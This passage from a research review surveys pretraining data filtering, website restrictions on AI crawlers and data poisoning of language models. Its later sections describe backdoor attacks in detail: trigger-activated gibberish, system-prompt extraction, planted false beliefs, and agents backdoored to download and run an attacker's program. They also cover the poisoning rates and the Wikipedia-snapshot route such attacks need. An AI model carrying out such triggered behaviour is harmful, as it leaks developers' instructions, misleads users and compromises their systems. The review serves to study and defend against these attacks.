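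These results support the advice in the *Pretrainer's Guide*, but the size of the benefit depends on how the model is detoxified. Ordinary fine-tuning gained less than two points from the toxic data. Strong steering gained 17, but it also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, and this loss was larger with the 4chan data. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, steered models became more toxic again. Li and colleagues call their work a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data, but that claim is too strong because they tested only small models trained on at most 26 billion tokens.

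In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered a body of knowledge, biology that could help someone make a weapon, out of the training data for models of 6.9 billion parameters. They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect keywords. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, over 8% of the total, while the milder one used a classifier to keep some of them in the last phase of training.

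The filtered models scored near chance when they judged each possible answer to a question separately, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably drop. The team then trained them on the missing material, an attack that anyone with a downloaded copy could attempt. The models withstood 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added in post-training had survived. Those safeguards also wore off quickly when the team fine-tuned models on harmless Wikipedia text, but the effect of filtering did not.

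Filtering did not stop models from using the answer when the team put a passage containing it into the prompt. A post-training method that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the team both fine-tuned a model and supplied the passage.

The two lines of research disagree less than they seem to because they filter different things. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities. A laboratory technique consists of exact details found in few documents, and a model that never trained on them cannot easily work them out. Insulting someone takes no special information, so a model can do it with what it learned from ordinary text. The team also examined models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better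 than models trained on unfiltered data. The team presents the distinction as a hypothesis, but it fits the evidence so far. For developers, this means a filter can be a lasting safeguard against a narrow set of dangerous facts, while a toxicity filter reduces bad output at first but may make later training less effective.

Developers can also add safety material during pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when this material entered training. Models were safest in ordinary use when it entered at the start or a fifth of the way through. The team also fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems to see whether harmless training would undo the protection, and an early start again worked best with one of their methods of generating text. Like the *Deep Ignorance* results, this suggests that some protection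 has to begin in pretraining, but it does not show that removing toxic text is the way to provide it.

Current practice combines data filtering with safety training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a model whose developers removed near-duplicates from the pretraining data to limit memorization. They also removed sensitive personal data and sexually explicit and similar content. They then trained a separate version of the model for safety and used it as one of two teachers for the final model. They plan to add filters for individual harms.

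It is uncertain how far the controlled experiments apply to such models. The models in the *Pretrainer's Guide* and the two 2025 studies have between one and seven billion parameters, and size can change the result. In the *Guide*, the age of the data affected the 1.5-billion-parameter models but had almost no effect on a 20-million-parameter model. Longpre and colleagues could run only one round of experiments, so differences of a percent or less may be due to chance. They used only English text and mostly tested models fine-tuned on a single task, while most people now just write a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested models without any chat training, using multiple-choice questions as a proxy for real danger.

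### Websites that restrict AI crawlers

Website owners can also keep text out of training data by refusing access to crawlers, the programs that collect it. Ippolito co-wrote *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), in which the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research collective, audited such refusals. The paper lists her as a senior advisor and one of five writing leads.

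The audit covered about 14,000 web domains used in three public training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. About 4,000 were the largest sources of text, and the team drew another 10,000 at random from the domains common to all three datasets. For each domain, they checked monthly archived copies of its terms of service and robots.txt file from January 2016 to April 2024. A robots.txt file lists which parts of a site named crawlers may visit. Compliance is voluntary, but the major search engines follow these rules. The team counted a domain's text as restricted if its robots.txt file barred at least one of the tracked AI developers or web archives from the whole site.

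By that measure, the restricted share of the three datasets rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and for news sites in that group it reached nearly 45%. Terms of service limited crawling or AI use for roughly half of the text, although the margins of error on that estimate are wide.

The counts overstate how much text is closed to any one company. Among the largest C4 sources, 25.9% of the text came from sites that barred OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic's and 4.1% for Meta's. Longpre and colleagues attribute part of the difference to owners who do not know every crawler's name or cannot keep their lists up to date. About 4.5% of sites blocked crawler names that Anthropic does not recognize as its own, but not the one it uses. Many other sites forbade crawling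 in their terms but had no robots.txt file to signal this to crawlers. The team proposed a new standard that would let owners permit or refuse particular uses, such as search or non-commercial research, without naming every company.

Crawlers that obey these rules lose recent news and forum posts first, so the datasets they build become older and less varied. In the *Pretrainer's Guide*, stale data and the loss of general web text both lowered scores. Obeying the rules also affects non-commercial work, because many site owners block Common Crawl, the non-profit web archive that academic researchers use. The team forecast that another 2% to 4% of the three datasets would become restricted by April 2025. Their measurements end in April 2024, so they cannot show how many sites restrict AI crawlers in 2026.

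## Poisoned pretraining data and what survives safety training

The filters in these experiments remove text that nobody wrote with model training in mind. Someone could also put text on the web to change how future models behave, which is known as data poisoning. The planted text may change a model's behaviour for everyone, or it may create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular string, called the trigger. The poisoning rate is the share of training tokens that the attacker controls.

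Until 2024, research on poisoning large language models concentrated on post-training data, since pretraining a new model for every experiment is expensive. But developers often check post-training data by hand, whereas anyone can edit an encyclopedia article or write a forum post that ends up in pretraining data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) was the first paper to test whether poison from pretraining still affects a model after post-training. Yiming Zhang and Javier Rando were equal lead authors, and Ippolito supervised the project jointly with Carlini and Florian Tramèr.

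### Four attacks on models trained from scratch

The team assumed an attacker who can add documents with any content to the pretraining data, up to 0.1% of its tokens. The attacker does not know the model's design, cannot choose when in training the documents appear, and cannot influence post-training.

The models followed the open design of OLMo and came in five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. The team pretrained a separate model for every attack at every size, each on 100 billion tokens, so a poisoning rate of 0.1% meant 100 million poisoned tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on clean example conversations and trained them on preferred answers (DPO). They called an attack persistent if it still had a measurable effect after both stages, so an attack could count as persistent even if it failed most of the time.

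The denial-of-service attack makes a model write gibberish when a prompt contains the trigger. A website owner could use it to stop chatbots from drawing on the site's pages. To detect gibberish, the team used perplexity, roughly the inverse of the probability that a second model gives the average token. If the second model gives each token a one-in-20 chance, the perplexity is 20. The team counted anything above 100 as gibberish. After post-training, the poisoned models wrote gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger. Without the trigger, their perplexity scores were indistinguishable from those of clean models, so ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor.

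Context extraction makes a model repeat its prompt, which may contain a developer's private instructions. The team measured how much of the prompt the model repeated in the right order and took the best of ten attempts. Poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under the handwritten attack from Zhang and Ippolito's earlier work on system prompts. The smallest poisoned model leaked slightly less than its clean counterpart.

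Belief manipulation needs no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asks about the subject. The team poisoned models to favour one product in each of 50 competing pairs and the false answer in each of 50 factual comparisons. They asked new questions about the same pairs and checked whether the model gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than its opposite. Poisoned models did so more often than clean ones, for both products and facts. One 7-billion-parameter model wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave wrong areas for both states.

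Only the jailbreaking attack failed. Its trigger was supposed to make a model comply with harmful requests, but tests with a safety classifier showed no consistent sign that poisoned models answered less safely than clean ones. The trigger still affected the poisoned models, often making their answers incoherent.

### The contrast with Sleeper Agents

This failure is compatible with *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which found that safety training did not remove backdoors. Hubinger's team installed their backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning models on large amounts of malicious data, and then applied clean safety training. Zhang and colleagues scattered their poison through 100 billion tokens of other text. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor that a model has already learned well, but it did not test whether an outsider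 can teach a model such a backdoor through web text.

Zhang and colleagues write that safety training overwrote the jailbreak, but they also suggest that their models were too weak to learn it. They cannot separate the two explanations because, before post-training, they judged the models only by reading example responses. In one of these, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a triggered request about smuggling drugs with near-nonsense.

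The stage at which the poison enters does not fully explain the contrast either. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the refusal examples used in fine-tuning was enough to make a jailbreak backdoor work on over 90% of triggered requests, but clean preference training deactivated it. The amount of malicious training may matter as much as its timing. The type of behaviour may matter too, since safety training teaches a model to refuse the requests a jailbreak is meant to unlock but teaches it little about gibberish.

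### How much poison the gibberish attack needs

The team repeated their most effective attack, denial of service, at lower poisoning rates.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens in 100 billion | Equivalent to one token in | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | 1,000 | Persisted |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 10,000 | Persisted about as strongly |
| 0.001% | 1 million | 100,000 | Clearly persisted |
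| 0.0001% | 100,000 | 1 million | Did not clearly persist |

Some summaries confuse the last two rows. A wiki entry credited to Rando and Tramèr, who both worked on the study, correctly gives the sufficient rate as 0.001% but then equates it with one token in a million, which is 0.0001%. The team tested the lower rates only for gibberish, so the study doesn't show that the other attacks would work at 0.001%.

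### Whether an attacker could control 0.1% of the data

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could reach 0.1% through Wikipedia alone. They rely on Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, who studied the copies of Wikipedia that developers download for training. Wikipedia makes these copies on a predictable schedule, and a malicious edit that is live when an article's turn comes remains in the copy even if editors soon remove it from the site. From records of past edits, and without changing any articles, the team estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of OLMo's pretraining data, which gives

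0.065 × 0.043 ≈ 0.0028

or about 0.28% of the dataset. Zhang and colleagues give the figure as 0.27%.

This estimate assumes favourable conditions. The 6.5% is the average chance that an edit gets into the copy, so an attacker would have to try to edit every article to poison that share. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that editing limits and bans would probably prevent an attacker from reaching 6.5%, although they also assumed only one attempt per article. The multiplication also assumes that the attacker replaces the whole text of each poisoned article.

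Wikipedia also makes up very little of some newer datasets. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer version of the dataset that Zhang and colleagues used. Poisoning 6.5% of those Wikipedia documents would affect about 0.004% of all documents. This is far below 0.1% but still above the rate at which the gibberish attack persisted, though shares of documents and tokens are not strictly comparable.

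### Filters, short training and model size

Zhang and colleagues added their poison to the dataset without first passing it through the filters that developers apply to web text. They expected the prompt-leaking and belief-changing documents to get past most filters because those documents are in ordinary English. Perplexity filters might catch gibberish, and toxicity filters might catch some of the jailbreaking examples.

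Graf and colleagues measured how much poison survives when it arrives through comments on web pages. They simulated the comments and posted none on real sites. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl had comments. The software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that contained them then passed the filters used for Dolma 3. The chance that poison aimed at a random page would reach the training data is therefore

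0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%. The comments averaged under 40 words, so even an attacker who tried every page would control a much smaller share of the tokens. The filters removed most of the poison, but they showed little sign of recognizing it, since they also rejected about 93% of pages with genuine comments.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish and prompt-repeating poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false or biased claims. So the gibberish attack, which needed the smallest share of poisoned data to persist in the 2024 study, may be among the easier ones to clean out of the data.

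Clean fine-tuning weakened the effect of belief-changing poison in experiments by Graf and colleagues. They pretrained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with 0.1% poison that favoured one company over a rival. After pretraining, the largest model preferred the attacker's company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Fine-tuning reduced the difference to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, it fell only from 18.6 points to 7.4. Zhang and colleagues could still measure shifted beliefs in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the two studies' results differ on how well such shifts last. Graf and colleagues tested only three pairs of companies and used different fine-tuning data, either of which could explain the difference.

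Another objection to the 2024 study is that its models trained on only about 5% of OLMo's full dataset. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained OLMo of that size. The team considered this a reasonable approximation but called for experiments with longer training. At the same poisoning rate, a full run would contain about 20 times as much poisoned and clean text, so the shorter training does not necessarily exaggerate the danger.

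The study also left the effect of model size unclear. Larger models leaked their prompts more readily, but the other attacks showed no clear pattern. Because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, the smallest had about 165 tokens per parameter and the largest about 14. Differences between them could come from size or from how much training each received per parameter.

### Harmless backdoors as tests

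University researchers can rarely afford full-scale pretraining, so Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers plant harmless backdoors in a large pretraining run at several poisoning rates and check which ones still work in the finished model. Developers would learn when poison survives their own pipelines, and researchers could use the backdoors as known targets for testing detection methods.

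The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model with versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters, took up the idea. According to *Apertus* (2025), they planted false facts about Pokémon and a trigger meant to make the model reply in German. They kept the amount of planted data very small and added none in post-training, to test whether the effects last. For separate experiments on memorization, they included a modified version of the invented events from *FictionalQA*.

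Planting backdoors might also help developers defend a model, because removing them could weaken an attacker's unknown backdoor. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied six models containing harmless backdoors and trained them to ignore one backdoor at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. But the method had little effect on backdoors that made a model produce one fixed sentence, unless the training targeted them directly. The backdoors came from the team and, in one family of models, partly from the models' developers, so the tests do not show how well the method would work against a real attacker's backdoor.

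### From a share of the data to a number of documents

Poisoning 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token dataset takes 10 billion tokens. If attackers needed to poison a fixed share of the data, larger datasets would make their task harder. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers do need a fixed share. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, and did not include Ippolito.

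They used the gibberish attack again, on models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, they trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in all. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

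The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. That total lies between the 100,000 tokens that did not clearly work in the 2024 study and the million that did. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different poisoned documents and the 2024 team measured the effect after post-training.

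The team found the same pattern with a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. It also held when they poisoned fine-tuning data, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected the attack. They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. If so, bigger datasets favour the attacker, who needs no more documents but has more places to put them. By Graf and colleagues' estimate for web comments, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training data.

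Souly and colleagues measured the pretraining attacks before any post-training, so they did not show that 250 documents are enough to affect a finished chatbot. Further pretraining on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Both behaviours they tested are simple, and more complicated ones may need more examples.

### Backdoors in agents that run commands

A backdoor could do more damage than producing gibberish if the model is an agent, meaning it carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent download and run an attacker's program. Ippolito was not involved, but her former co-authors Carlini, Jagielski, Rando and Yiming Zhang were.

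The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then applied clean fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The trigger was either ordinary text that could occur naturally in a user's request or a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The table shows results for the more effective of two styles of poisoned document. It gives the share of triggered requests for which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

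| Parameters | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the best of 32 attempts makes the attack look stronger than counting a single attempt would. A backdoor that worked 1% of the time on every request would score about 28%. The team chose this measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. Results also depended heavily on the style of the poison. With the less effective style, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 3.2% on ordinary text and zero on the rare string.

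Poisoned models did as well as clean ones on capability tests and almost never issued the command without a trigger. Attack success rates were low right after pretraining and rose only after fine-tuning taught the models the format in which agents receive requests, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model could miss the backdoor.

At lower poisoning rates, the team tested only the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string, and trained one model per rate. The command appeared for 0.8% of requests at a rate of 0.01% and for 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). The team attributes the higher score at the lower rate to chance. These runs suggest some effect can survive at very low rates, but they cannot show how fast it weakens.

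Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but production models are orders of magnitude larger than the ones they tested. They assumed that the poison had already entered the dataset, and every attack used one fixed command. They do not know whether an attacker could plant more flexible behaviour, such as writing subtly insecure code to suit each project. Because filters would have to catch nearly every poisoned document, the team recommends also controlling what agents can do by running them in isolation with few permissions, screening their commands and asking a person to confirm risky ones.
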